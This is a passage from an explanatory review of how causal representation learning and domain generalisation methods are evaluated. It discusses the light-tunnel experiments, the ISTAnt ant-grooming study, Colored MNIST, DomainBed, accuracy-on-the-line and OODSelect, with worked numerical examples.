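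CITRIS assigns groups of learned coordinates to factors, and a network then tries to predict each factor from each group. Ideally, R² is 1 for a factor's own group and 0 for the others. On real images, R² averaged 0.092 for a factor's own group, while the highest R² for any other group averaged 0.620. The learned coordinates therefore contained some information about the factors, but in the wrong groups. The original CITRIS uses the true factor values to choose which training checkpoint to keep. Gamella and colleagues left this step out as unrealistic, and their checks during training did not suggest that it would have changed the result.

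### What the simulated copy can and cannot explain

A CRL method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training doesn't find the solution its theorem describes. The copy was meant to distinguish these cases. The contrastive method succeeds on the copy, which shows that training can work with these five factors, this causal graph and this amount of data. Something about the real images must therefore cause the method's failure on them.

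Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method fails because it has to detect small changes caused by interventions, which is harder in noisy images. This is plausible, but the simulated images also smooth out some of the fine reflections from the polariser frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show whether noise alone is enough to make the method fail.

The comparison is much less informative for the other two methods, because they failed on both versions. Noise is probably not the main reason, but training, network design and sample size remain possible causes. For multiview, the researchers could narrow down the causes. The encoders for the angle sensors worked, but the image encoder missed the angles. When trained with labels, the same image encoder predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993, so the network can extract them, but it did not learn to do so from the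 multiview training.

If the smoothed reflections no longer show the two angles separately, the simulated images also violate the invertibility assumption. A labelled test on these images could check this.

Poor settings seem unlikely to explain the contrastive method's failure. Its average R² on the tunnel data stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings. The researchers also repeated synthetic experiments from the original publications and asked the methods' developers for help. Still, small choices could matter a great deal. In early trials, the contrastive method failed whenever the noise in the causal model had a nonzero mean, which a user with real data can't control.

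### A narrower claim

In the abstract published in the 2025 conference proceedings, Gamella and colleagues describe the tunnel as a system that satisfies the core assumptions of CRL and on which the methods "are expected to work". They later revised the paper after discussions with Locatello and colleagues. In the new abstract, they claim only that the tunnel satisfies the "basic problem setup" of CRL and that the methods fail to recover the factors consistently. According to an erratum, the revision clarifies whether the mixing function is invertible and corrects a mistake about R². The revised main text still refers to core assumptions.

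The narrower wording is more accurate because the tunnel's noise violates an assumption of the contrastive method, although the tunnel does have hidden causes and an invertible mixing function. The results therefore don't refute any identifiability theorem. They are still discouraging for anyone who wants to use these methods, since every real camera produces noise.

R² was hard to interpret because the tunnel's inputs influence each other. In the comparison that should isolate colour, the code predicted the second angle with an R² of 0.643, although it should contain no separate information about that angle. The method may still have worked, because a code that captures one factor can also partly predict any factor correlated with it. Yao and colleagues cite the tunnel study as a warning about such scores, but they tested their alternative, T-MEX, on other data. As of late 2026, nobody appears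 to have published a result in which a CRL method recovers all five inputs from the tunnel images.

Such a success would also be weaker evidence than the failures are. A program draws the inputs, so the causal graph among them is as artificial as in any simulation. The tunnel can test assumptions about cameras and sensors, but not whether real causes follow linear relations or change one at a time. It also has only five factors and a fixed scene. Gamella and colleagues therefore treat only failure as informative. They also favoured methods with available code, and one method can't represent a whole family.

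### Easier tasks on the same device

Other researchers give their methods the tunnel's measured variables, which removes the step that the CRL methods failed at. The remaining task can still be hard. In *CausalArena* (2026), the classical algorithm GIES found 72% of the true arrows using both observational and interventional data from the tunnel, but only 42% of the arrows it proposed were correct. Its SHD was 71, which is worse than the 57 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

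The tunnel can also test prediction under a known shift. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the mechanism that produces the label itself to change. Their method needs an effect of the label whose own mechanism stays the same. Suppose a sensor reads 2 on average for label A and 6 for label B in every environment. If otherwise similar, unlabelled objects in a new environment average 5, a share p of them must have label B, where

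2(1 − p) + 6p = 5,

so p is 0.75. The method can update its predictions in this way without any labels from the new environment. It did better than the standard and invariance-based methods in their comparison on tunnel data. This is evidence that causal knowledge can help under a real shift, provided that someone has already identified the variables.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) includes an experiment on tunnel images, but it uses fixed CLIP features instead of learning a causal representation. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset as the CRL tests. Its task is to predict how red light affects the last visible-light sensor while the polariser angles stay hidden, so the model has to handle unobserved causes but not recover them.

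### A failure that a synthetic grid missed

Experiments with the Causal Chambers have also revealed a problem with forecasting models. These models take past values of a control, such as price or fan speed, and an outcome, such as sales or air pressure. A user can then enter two plans for the control and compare the forecasts. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) tests whether the difference between the forecasts reflects the effect of changing the control. Bai set the criteria for classifying results before running any models and listed the later amendments.

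The main test used a grid of synthetic systems in which a third variable influences both the control and the outcome. For example, a shop may raise its prices when demand is high, so high prices accompany high sales without causing them. Bai compared each model's answer after a history of this kind with its answer after a history in which the control varied independently:

confounding gap = estimated effect after a confounded history − estimated effect after a randomised history

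A model that correctly identifies the effect has a gap of zero. All four models had large gaps, which grew with the strength of the confounding. When the third variable was hidden, the gaps grew between 1.0 and 1.6 times as fast as those of a simple regression. When given randomised histories, three of the models estimated between 81% and 97% of the true effect. The results from the grid suggested that the models respond roughly correctly to randomised data and too strongly to confounded data.

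The pattern was different in the two physical systems, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, the control was the load of the intake fan, the third variable was the load of the exhaust fan, and the outcome was air pressure. In the light tunnel, the control was red light, the third variable was green light, and the outcome was the reading of a colour sensor. The settings followed random walks, so Bai could estimate the true effects from all the data together. Over a short stretch, however, two random walks often rise or fall together by chance, which confounds the data from that stretch.

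The pretrained models reproduced only 20–50% of the true effect in the wind tunnel and 60–80% in the light tunnel. The accidental confounding hardly affected their outputs, because the models responded too little to the control and did not respond to the third variable. On the grid, the same result would have looked like correct causal reasoning.

A fix that worked on the grid did not work reliably in the wind and light tunnels either. Bai trained one of the models further on 3,000 synthetic series with randomised controls, which reduced its confounding gap by about 80%. Its response then rose to 65–73% of the true effect in the wind tunnel, but to 160–210% in the light tunnel. Training on a wider range of scales reduced the overshoot but did not fix the weak response in the wind tunnel.

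The light-tunnel result rests on only 80 stretches of data, and it isn't clear which property of the real systems weakens the response. But the audit shows how a synthetic test can suggest the wrong problem. It also shows that good information in a representation is not enough to produce good forecasts. On the synthetic data, a simple linear classifier could determine with 96% accuracy whether the history was randomised, using only one model's internal representation. A linear predictor could estimate the true effect from the same representation with an R² of 0.7 to 0.8. The model's forecasts did not make proper use of this information.

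### ISTAnt: a real question about ants

*Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks* (Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues, 2024) started from a question in biology, whether the type of particle on an ant affects how much its nestmates groom it to remove the particles. In each trial, the biologists applied one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random, to one ant and filmed it with two untreated nestmates. The resulting dataset, ISTAnt, has 44 ten-minute videos, in which experts who did not know the treatments marked when grooming took place. Yao and colleagues later used ISTAnt to test T-MEX.

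The researchers know which treatment each ant received, and they know from the experts when grooming occurred. They don't know the true effect of the treatment, so they use the effect calculated from the experts' labels as the reference:

effect = average grooming with particle 1 − average grooming with particle 2

A model receives labels for only some of the videos and predicts grooming in the others. The researchers then calculate the effect from its predictions and compare it with the reference. ISTAnt thus tests whether a representation leads to the right answer to one causal question. It can't measure whether the representation recovers all the factors behind the videos, because nobody has a full list of them.

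A highly accurate model can still give a wrong estimate of an effect. Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames with particle 1 and 15% with particle 2, an effect of 5 percentage points. A model labels 95% of all frames correctly, but all its errors are missed grooming in the particle 1 videos, which make up half of the data. It therefore misses grooming in 10% of the particle 1 frames. The estimated rates are 10% for particle 1 and 15% for particle 2, so the estimated effect is −5 points. If the errors had been spread evenly over both groups, they would have cancelled out. Cadei and colleagues prove that, with equal groups, the error in the effect can be as large as twice the model's error rate.

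They then trained 6,480 models, each consisting of a frozen pretrained image encoder and a small network on top. Even among models with a balanced accuracy above 95%, the estimated effect was off by as much as 50% in either direction. Several ordinary choices contributed to such errors:

- **Which videos receive labels.** When only a few videos had labels, choosing them at random gave less biased estimates than choosing them by recording batch or by position under the camera. A model trained on some positions has to work on unfamiliar backgrounds elsewhere, which makes this an OOD test.
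- **Which encoder the model uses.** An encoder called MAE, which had learned by filling in missing parts of images, did clearly worse than the other five. Its code changed most between positions, which suggests that it represents the background more than the small ants.
- **Whether predictions are rounded.** Suppose a model gives uncertain frames a 60% chance of grooming with particle 1 and 40% with particle 2, and both numbers are correct on average. The effect is 20 points. Rounding each prediction to yes or no turns it into 100 points. Across the trained models, rounding significantly increased the bias.
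- **How researchers pick the final model.** With few labels, all from certain batches, the most accurate model on the validation videos underestimated the effect by 18%. The model with the smallest error in the effect on those videos underestimated it by 11%.

These results come from one experiment, and the encoders stayed frozen, so training them further might have reduced the bias. Cadei and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis on coloured images of digits for which they had set the true effect. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model suits a causal question, even when the treatment is random.

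However, the ISTAnt study did not test any of the CRL methods from the light tunnel. Methods that rely on interventions would need researchers to control the ants' grooming directly. Multiview methods would need pairs of images known to show the same behaviour, which nobody can construct without already having the labels. Most of the theory also assumes continuous factors, but grooming is either present or absent. Cadei and colleagues recommend that CRL researchers start from a real question like this one and work back to assumptions that fit it.

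*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) uses ISTAnt as a case study and assumes that the treatment affects grooming in the same way in every video and position. *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences* considers a harder task, in which the model learns from a labeled experiment and is applied to a similar one with no labels. The resulting estimate is valid if the predictions are correct on average within each relevant group, even if some individual predictions are wrong. Its training method, designed to preserve this property in new experiments, gave the first valid estimate of the ISTAnt effect without labels from the target experiment.

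All these studies assume that the biologists know which behaviour to measure. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* drops this assumption and searches a pretrained model's internal representation for any feature that the treatment changes. The results are again hard to interpret, because with thousands of features, some will differ between the groups by chance, and one real effect can show up in many entangled features. The study therefore uses a step-by-step search that accounts for both problems.

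### Gene perturbation

Biologists can also switch off a chosen gene in a cell and measure the activity of many other genes. These experiments give CRL researchers many known interventions on a system that nobody designed for their research. In 2023, for example, Lopez and colleagues built a model of single cells on the assumption that mechanism shifts are sparse.

But researchers who know which gene was switched off still don't know the hidden factors that the change affects. A cell has no equivalent of the light tunnel's five inputs, so they cannot compute MCC for a learned code. Gamella and colleagues argue that real datasets without known factors can illustrate a possible use of a method but can't show in any depth whether its assumptions hold. Researchers can still hold out some genes or combinations of genes and compare the predicted cells with the measured ones. This tests the predictions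 directly, but a model could pass without recovering the true factors.

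## Tests that use real-world shifts when the true causes are unknown

For most real data, nobody made a controlled change, such as switching off a known gene, and nobody has a list of the factors behind the observations. A tissue slide may come with only a diagnosis and the name of a hospital. As a substitute test, researchers can train on data from some hospitals, cameras or regions, test on data from others, and check whether a method meant to use causal features does better than ERM on the new sources. This test comes from domain generalisation, a field in which each hospital or camera is called a domain.

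In Camelyon17, a typical dataset, models learn to detect tumours in slides from three hospitals and are then tested on slides from a fourth. Hospitals collect and stain samples differently, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists the resulting artefacts among the features that may help in training but reduce accuracy at test time. Other widely used datasets are Terra Incognita, which has camera-trap photographs of animals at four locations, and PACS, which has the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

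A test on a real-world shift assumes that causal features keep their relation to the label in the new domain and that shortcuts lose theirs. The assumption about shortcuts is hard to check. In pathology, for example, if researchers don't know which staining artefacts a model uses, they can't tell whether slides from a new hospital have the same ones.

### Colored MNIST: how far must the shortcut shift?

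In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is known because Arjovsky and colleagues built it into the dataset, which they introduced in 2019. They labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit is below five, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the altered label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

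If the two training domains are equally large, a rule that follows colour is right on 85% of the training images, and one that follows shape on 75%. As with the blurred red and blue objects in the first section, the most accurate rule in training is to follow colour every time.

The outcome at test depends on how often colour still agrees with the label:

| Colour agrees with the label in | Colour rule | Shape rule |
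|---|---|---|
| 80% of test images | 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% (random colours) | 50% | 75% |
| 10% (the standard test) | 10% | 75% |

The shape rule is more accurate than the shortcut only if the agreement falls below 75%. With 80% agreement at test, the shortcut has weakened and the test data are OOD, but a method that had correctly learned to use shape would score five points less than ERM and appear to have failed.

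The shape rule isn't the best possible rule in the standard test either, because predicting the opposite of the label each colour indicated in training would score 90%. No method could learn this from the training domains, but a few labelled test images would reveal it.

The two training domains do contain a hint that colour is unreliable. Colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one and 80% in the other, while shape is equally accurate in both. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to use such differences by looking for a representation on which a single predictor is optimal in every training domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) still uses the 90% and 80% domains to compare IRM with ERM and its own method. That method also takes a causal diagram as input and minimises the worst error that the diagram allows.

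Changing the training domains can matter as much as changing the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to the usual three. The baseline methods' worst-case accuracy was still far from their median when colour agreed with the label in 70% of the new domain's images, but came much closer when colour agreed in only 20%.

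For a model that will face the standard test, adding the 70% domain to training gives colour an average agreement with the label of (90 + 80 + 70) / 3 = 80%, so colour is still a better rule than shape, which agrees 75% of the time. Adding the reversed domain instead lowers colour's average to (90 + 80 + 20) / 3 ≈ 63%, so ERM now gets a lower training error by using shape. A benchmark with this extra domain would make ERM look robust, although the algorithm is unchanged.

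### DomainBed and the problem of choosing a model

By 2020, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for domain generalisation and usually reported gains over ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test suite of seven datasets, including Colored MNIST. In its experiments, carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art. The paper's first version compared nine algorithms, and the 2021 conference version compared fourteen. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation protocols.

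One source of inconsistency was how researchers chose the final model from among many training runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for this choice, and they tested three such rules. Colored MNIST shows why the rule matters. Suppose a method produces one model that uses colour and another that uses shape:

- If researchers choose by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, they pick the colour model, by 85% to 75%.
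- If they train on one domain and validate on the other, the colour model again scores at least 80% and wins.
- If they validate on images from the test domain, they pick the shape model, but they have then used labels from a domain that was supposed to be unseen.

Model selection can erase the benefit of a good method, and it can improve a mediocre method's results if it uses data from the test domain.

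WILDS, a suite released in 2021, uses ten real-world datasets, including Camelyon17, satellite images and online comments. Accuracy still dropped sharply, even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks. Later comparisons found no specialised method that consistently beats empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on either suite.

For CRL, these results have two possible explanations. The specialised methods may not find the causal features, or the test domains may not break the shortcuts, in which case ERM can use them without losing accuracy. *OoD Bench* (2022) gives some reason to suspect the datasets. It separates diversity shift, such as a new style of image, from correlation shift, a change in the relation between a feature and the label, and notes that researchers had long concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift. A model trained on photographs can fail on sketches because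 it has never seen one, whether or not it relied on a shortcut.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported a regularity that made the question more pressing. They trained many models on the same data and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy. On a wide range of benchmarks, the points fell close to a rising straight line. This pattern became known as accuracy on the line. A common formal version requires, for every model,

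|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε,

where a is a constant, positive when the line rises, and ε is a small tolerance. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so that a gain from 97% to 98% counts for more than one from 60% to 61%.

Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. If higher ID accuracy nearly always brings higher OOD accuracy, a developer can simply improve ID accuracy.

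Colored MNIST shows how the pattern depends on the shift. Suppose a model follows colour on a share q of the images, picked at random, and follows shape on the rest. Its accuracy in per cent is

- 75 + 10q in training,
- 75 + 5q at test if colour agrees with the label in 80% of test images,
- 75 − 65q at test if it agrees in 10%.

| Share of images on which the model follows colour | Training | Test, 80% agreement | Test, 10% agreement |
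|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| ½ | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 10% |

At 80% agreement, the models lie on a rising line, and the one that relies most on the shortcut is best in both domains. At 10% agreement, the same models lie on a steeply falling line.

But a rising line doesn't prove that the shift is harmless. Suppose every model follows colour on half the images, and the models differ only in how well they recognise shapes. A model that is right on 60% of the other images scores 72.5% in training and 35% in the standard test. A model that recognises shapes perfectly scores 80% and 42.5%. These scores lie on a rising line, although every model loses 37.5 percentage points in the test because of the shortcut. To expose the shortcut, researchers need models that differ in how much they use it. This may be why Teney and colleagues, who used a more diverse set of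 models in 2023, found real datasets on which the correlation was weak or negative.

A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is also ambiguous. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to produce one, and that larger datasets don't fix this and can make it worse.

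### Which shifts can reveal reliance on a shortcut

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) examines when a domain generalisation dataset can stand in for a test of causal representations. According to its theory, the non-causal correlations with the label must reverse in the test domain, or their signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The paper also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

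The standard Colored MNIST test meets the condition by reversing the link between colour and answer, and a test with random colours would meet it by removing that link. A test in which colour and answer agree 80% of the time does not weaken the link enough. How much the link must weaken depends on how good the causal clue is. If only 5% of the answers in Colored MNIST had been changed instead of 25%, shape would have been right 95% of the time and would have been the better rule even in training.

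In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) extend this with conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. Accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold, so Salaudeen and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. They call a benchmark misspecified if its test data contain no harmful change in spurious correlations. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line.

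Only a few datasets passed. To find more, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can change which patients come to a hospital, and which other signs accompany a disease, much more than switching hospitals would. They also advise against averaging results over many datasets, since the average can hide the results from the few that test the question of interest.

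Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will still do well at a new hospital if doctors there also use tubes, so testing it on this real-world shift would not reveal the shortcut. The model fails on patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet, and these are the patients who need the diagnosis.

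The audit's reasoning is sound for datasets that show a falling line for a known reason, as Colored MNIST does. For other datasets, the label "misspecified" depends on which models the researchers trained, as the example of the poor and perfect readers shows. The audit also treats the test set as a whole, so it could miss untreated patients in the new hospital's data if there are too few of them to affect the average.

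### Subsets in which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such hidden groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with many architectures and settings, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of S test examples on which ID and OOD accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible. Trying every subset is infeasible, so each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent minimises

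correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the subset close to the required size. The method requires only a record of which models were right, not any information about the patients or images.

The table shows the largest subset for each dataset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The shares follow from the published counts.

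| Dataset | Full test set | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects from four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

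On the full test sets, the same models followed the usual pattern. For Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all images but −0.77 over a selected 1,000. For the X-rays, it was 0.85 over all images but −0.99 over a selected 30,000. PACS, where the test images are sketches, showed very little of this reversal, which fits the idea that a new style is mainly a diversity shift.

Civil Comments shows that conclusions about a dataset can depend heavily on the level of detail. Stanford HAI reports that the earlier audit found spurious correlations to be a concern in this dataset. Yet in the OODSelect study, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.98 over the full test set, a clear case of accuracy on the line.

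### Could the selection create the effect?

A method that searches through thousands of examples for a negative correlation might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the procedure on another 20%, and measured the final correlations on the remaining 20%. Chance patterns in the first group would not recur in the last. For the X-rays, they also repeated the analysis with entirely different architectures in the two groups. The negative correlation became weaker but didn't disappear.

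Three other ways of choosing examples did not produce the effect. Random subsets had roughly the same positive correlation as the full set, except when they were very small. Choosing the images least similar to the training images, as measured by the pretrained encoder CLIP, also often gave positive correlations. Choosing the examples that most models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero. The researchers take this as evidence that OODSelect does more than collect difficult or mislabelled examples.

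This last control is weaker than it looks. The published correlation is exactly 0.00 for the hardest 10 to 1,000 X-rays, probably because every model got all of them wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. For the hardest 7,500, it is −0.44. Label errors could contribute to this negative correlation, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label and so be counted as mistaken. This would also happen with models that weren't used to select the X-rays.

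The sizes of the subsets can also mislead, because a subset with a negative trend can include many images on which better models do better. Before the Φ⁻¹ transform, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset is the average of the covariances for the individual examples. Suppose that, out of 100 images, better models do better on 60 and worse on 40, always by the same amount. The overall trend is positive. If we remove 25 of the 60, the remaining 75 images have a negative trend, although better models do worse on only 40 of them. The figure of 77% for the X-rays therefore doesn't mean that a shortcut harms 77% of patients. The published results are consistent with larger subsets including more images on which better models do better, since the correlation rises from −0.99 at 30,000 images to −0.83 at 50,000 and −0.02 at 60,000.

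The effect is real for these examples, but the selection doesn't establish its cause. A stronger test would be to describe the selected images, use that description to pick out new images from the same hospital, and check whether better models do worse on those too. Among the X-rays, the finding "Pleural Other" occurred in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, and the groups also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences are statistically significant but modest. For the other datasets, language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions of the selected photographs.

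Researchers also disagree about what counts as a spurious correlation. Some hold that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on average in the new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation such as the one between occupation and gender can persist in both training and test data and still cause errors for the people it doesn't fit. Their reply is convincing for CRL benchmarks, because average performance doesn't show which features a model uses.

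### Do causal features win when researchers pick them by hand?

All the tests so far use images or text, where a method has to find the causal features before it can use them. Tabular data removes this step. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt sorted the columns for 16 prediction tasks into causal, arguably causal and other features, and trained predictors on different selections. Predictors that used all the features did better in new domains than those restricted to causal ones.

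This challenges the premise of CRL more directly than the DomainBed results do. A failure on images can mean that the encoder missed the causal variables. Here the variables were already in the table, and using only the causal ones still made predictions worse.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps, which concern income, public health coverage and voting. They compared how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains (concept shift). Many of the features with the largest changes were among those Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for income. For many of the other features, the relation barely changed, which helps explain why a model with access to them did better.

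They illustrate the point with an equation in which x is the causal feature and r is a list of non-causal ones:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

In training, s is 1. At test, s is either 1 or −1, and a value of −1 reverses the relation between r and y. Linear regression on all the features performed better than regression on x alone when s was 1, but worse when s was −1.

The equation also gives the results in between. Assume that the features in r are independent of x and of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise has variance 1. A regression on all the features learns the coefficients for s = 1, so its expected squared error at test is 1 + (1 − s)²·‖b‖². For the regression on x alone, it is 1 + s²·‖b‖². With ‖b‖² = 1, this gives:

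| s at test | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The two predictors break even at s = ½ for any value of b, so the causal predictor does better only when the non-causal relation loses more than half its strength. As in Colored MNIST, the model that uses all the features does better under a moderate shift.

The equation computes y from r, as if r were a cause of y whose effect changes sign. In most examples of shortcuts, y causes r instead, as when a diagnosis leads to a chest tube. The arithmetic still shows the role of the shift's size, but the equation models unstable statistical relations rather than a particular causal structure.

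Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the tasks did not meet the assumptions under which causal features should transfer. Either some features were misclassified, or unmeasured variables influenced both the features and the target. A third possibility is that a feature is a true cause but its effect differs between places. For example, if employers discriminate more in one region than in another, race affects income in both but not equally. The classification is then correct, but the assumption that mechanisms stay the same fails.

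The reply explains the results, but they still matter in practice. Two researchers sorted the columns carefully and still did not get a stable set, and a user of CRL would face the same problem without named columns. Choosing features by their measured stability doesn't solve this, because measuring it requires labels from the new domain. Machlanski and colleagues add that non-causal features can be legitimately useful. A doctor who predicts an illness only from its causes ignores the symptoms, which may be just as reliable in the next hospital. Causes may also be so noisy in the records that they carry little information.

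### When a few labels from the new domain are available

A hospital that adopts a model can often label some of its own cases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* analyses how much causal knowledge helps linear regression in this situation. In its running example, a skin cancer model trained on one group of patients has to work for another group with different skin tones. The causes of the disease affect it in the same way in both groups. One symptom looks different on different skin, and nobody knows whether a second symptom also differs between the groups. Using only the causes is safe. Adding the second symptom is better if it is the same in both groups, but data from the original patients can't show whether it is, no matter how many patients there are.

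The learner therefore trains one model for each plausible set of features on the large source dataset and uses n labelled target examples to decide between them. Whether this works depends on the margin Δ, which is how much worse the other candidates are than the best one in the new domain. With m candidates, enough source data and a limited change in the distribution of the features, a margin of about

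Δ ≈ log(m) / n

is sufficient. The researchers also prove that this is essentially the limit. With a smaller margin, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates, even if one of them is excellent and the source data are infinite.

The estimates here are rough and ignore constant factors. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, so with 100 labelled target examples the required margin is 6.9 / 100 ≈ 0.07. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on those examples can add about √0.07 ≈ 0.26 to the error. Ignoring the source data and fitting a new regression adds about 10 / 100 = 0.1, so a naive use of causal knowledge can be worse than not using it. The paper's algorithm avoids this by first discarding candidates that differ too much from the newly fitted regression, then repeatedly comparing the rest with a weighted combination of them.

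With d features and large enough margins, the algorithm needs only about d labelled examples to come within ε of the best possible error, whereas a new regression needs on the order of d/ε. Large margins tend to come from large shifts. In the sign-change equation with ‖b‖² = 1, the two predictors' errors differ by |1 − 2s|, which is 3 after a full reversal and 0 at the break-even point.

The study gives two reasons why ERM so often beats invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks. The source domains usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and even the correct invariant features may predict poorly in a specific new domain. Both problems would remain even if every algorithm worked perfectly. The theory also assumes the features are given, so a CRL method that has to learn them from images would add its own errors.

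How many training domains would be enough to identify invariant features? Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, find that their diversity matters more than their number. They measure diversity by γ, the largest typical difference between domains in the spurious features when the invariant ones are held fixed. If γ is 0, even unlimited data may not separate the two kinds of feature. Otherwise, in a linear model with Gaussian noise and shifts that affect every spurious direction, the number of samples needed per domain is proportional to

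k(d − k) / (number of domains × γ²),

where k of the d dimensions are invariant. Multiplying by the number of domains shows that the total depends only on γ and the dimensions. More domains of the same kind just spread the same total more thinly.

If the formula applied to Colored MNIST, replacing the 80% training domain with a 20% one would widen the gap from 10 percentage points to 70 and reduce the samples needed by a factor of about 49. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where the data suffice in principle, but no fast algorithm can find the invariant features if an unproved assumption about computational hardness holds. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that hospital data resemble them.

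### From a good score to the encoder

A score in a new domain depends on both the encoder and the downstream predictor. In Colored MNIST, an encoder that turns every image grey removes the colour shortcut, and a good predictor on top of it reaches about 75% test accuracy, even though the encoder has discarded one of the factors. A perfectly disentangled encoder scores only 10% if its predictor relies on colour. The grey encoder then ranks far higher on test accuracy, although the disentangled one is better on all of the recovery scores.

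*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) confirms this separation in experiments. Holding the representation fixed isolated the failures that came from the classifier, and correcting these significantly improved generalisation, even with the most basic algorithms. The study concludes that representations that look the same in every domain are neither necessary nor sufficient for success in a new one.

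A model may also score well for reasons unrelated to the method being tested. It may use a shortcut that also holds in the new hospital, as with the chest tubes, or it may benefit from a stronger pretrained network. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the second possibility about recent improvements.

When a shift is known to break a particular shortcut, a good score limits how much the model can have used it. In the standard Colored MNIST test, following shape gives 75% accuracy and following colour gives 10%, so a model that reaches 70% can have followed colour on at most about 8% of the images (75 − 65 × 0.08 ≈ 70). The same calculation isn't possible for tissue slides from a fourth hospital, because nobody knows how accurate the shortcut or the intended rule is on those slides.

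## What a more realistic evaluation would need to show

Real images alone don't solve this problem. A model could score well on slides from a fourth hospital for several reasons, and using causal features is only one of them. Psychologists have long had similar difficulties with their tests, and two of their concepts apply here. Ecological validity, in today's usual sense, is the extent to which results carry over to the conditions researchers care about. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

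### Ecological and construct validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" for something narrower, the correlation between a perceptible cue and what it indicates. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour is a cue to the label, and its correlation with the label is about 0.7 in training and −0.8 at test. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how later psychologists confused ecological validity with representative design, Brunswik's method for making experiments generalise.

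In a representative design, researchers specify the situations they want to generalise to, then sample their test situations from these. If they have to construct the situations, they preserve the natural frequencies of the variables and the correlations between them. The justification is ordinary sampling theory, which allows researchers to generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled (Hammond, 1998, *Representative Design*).

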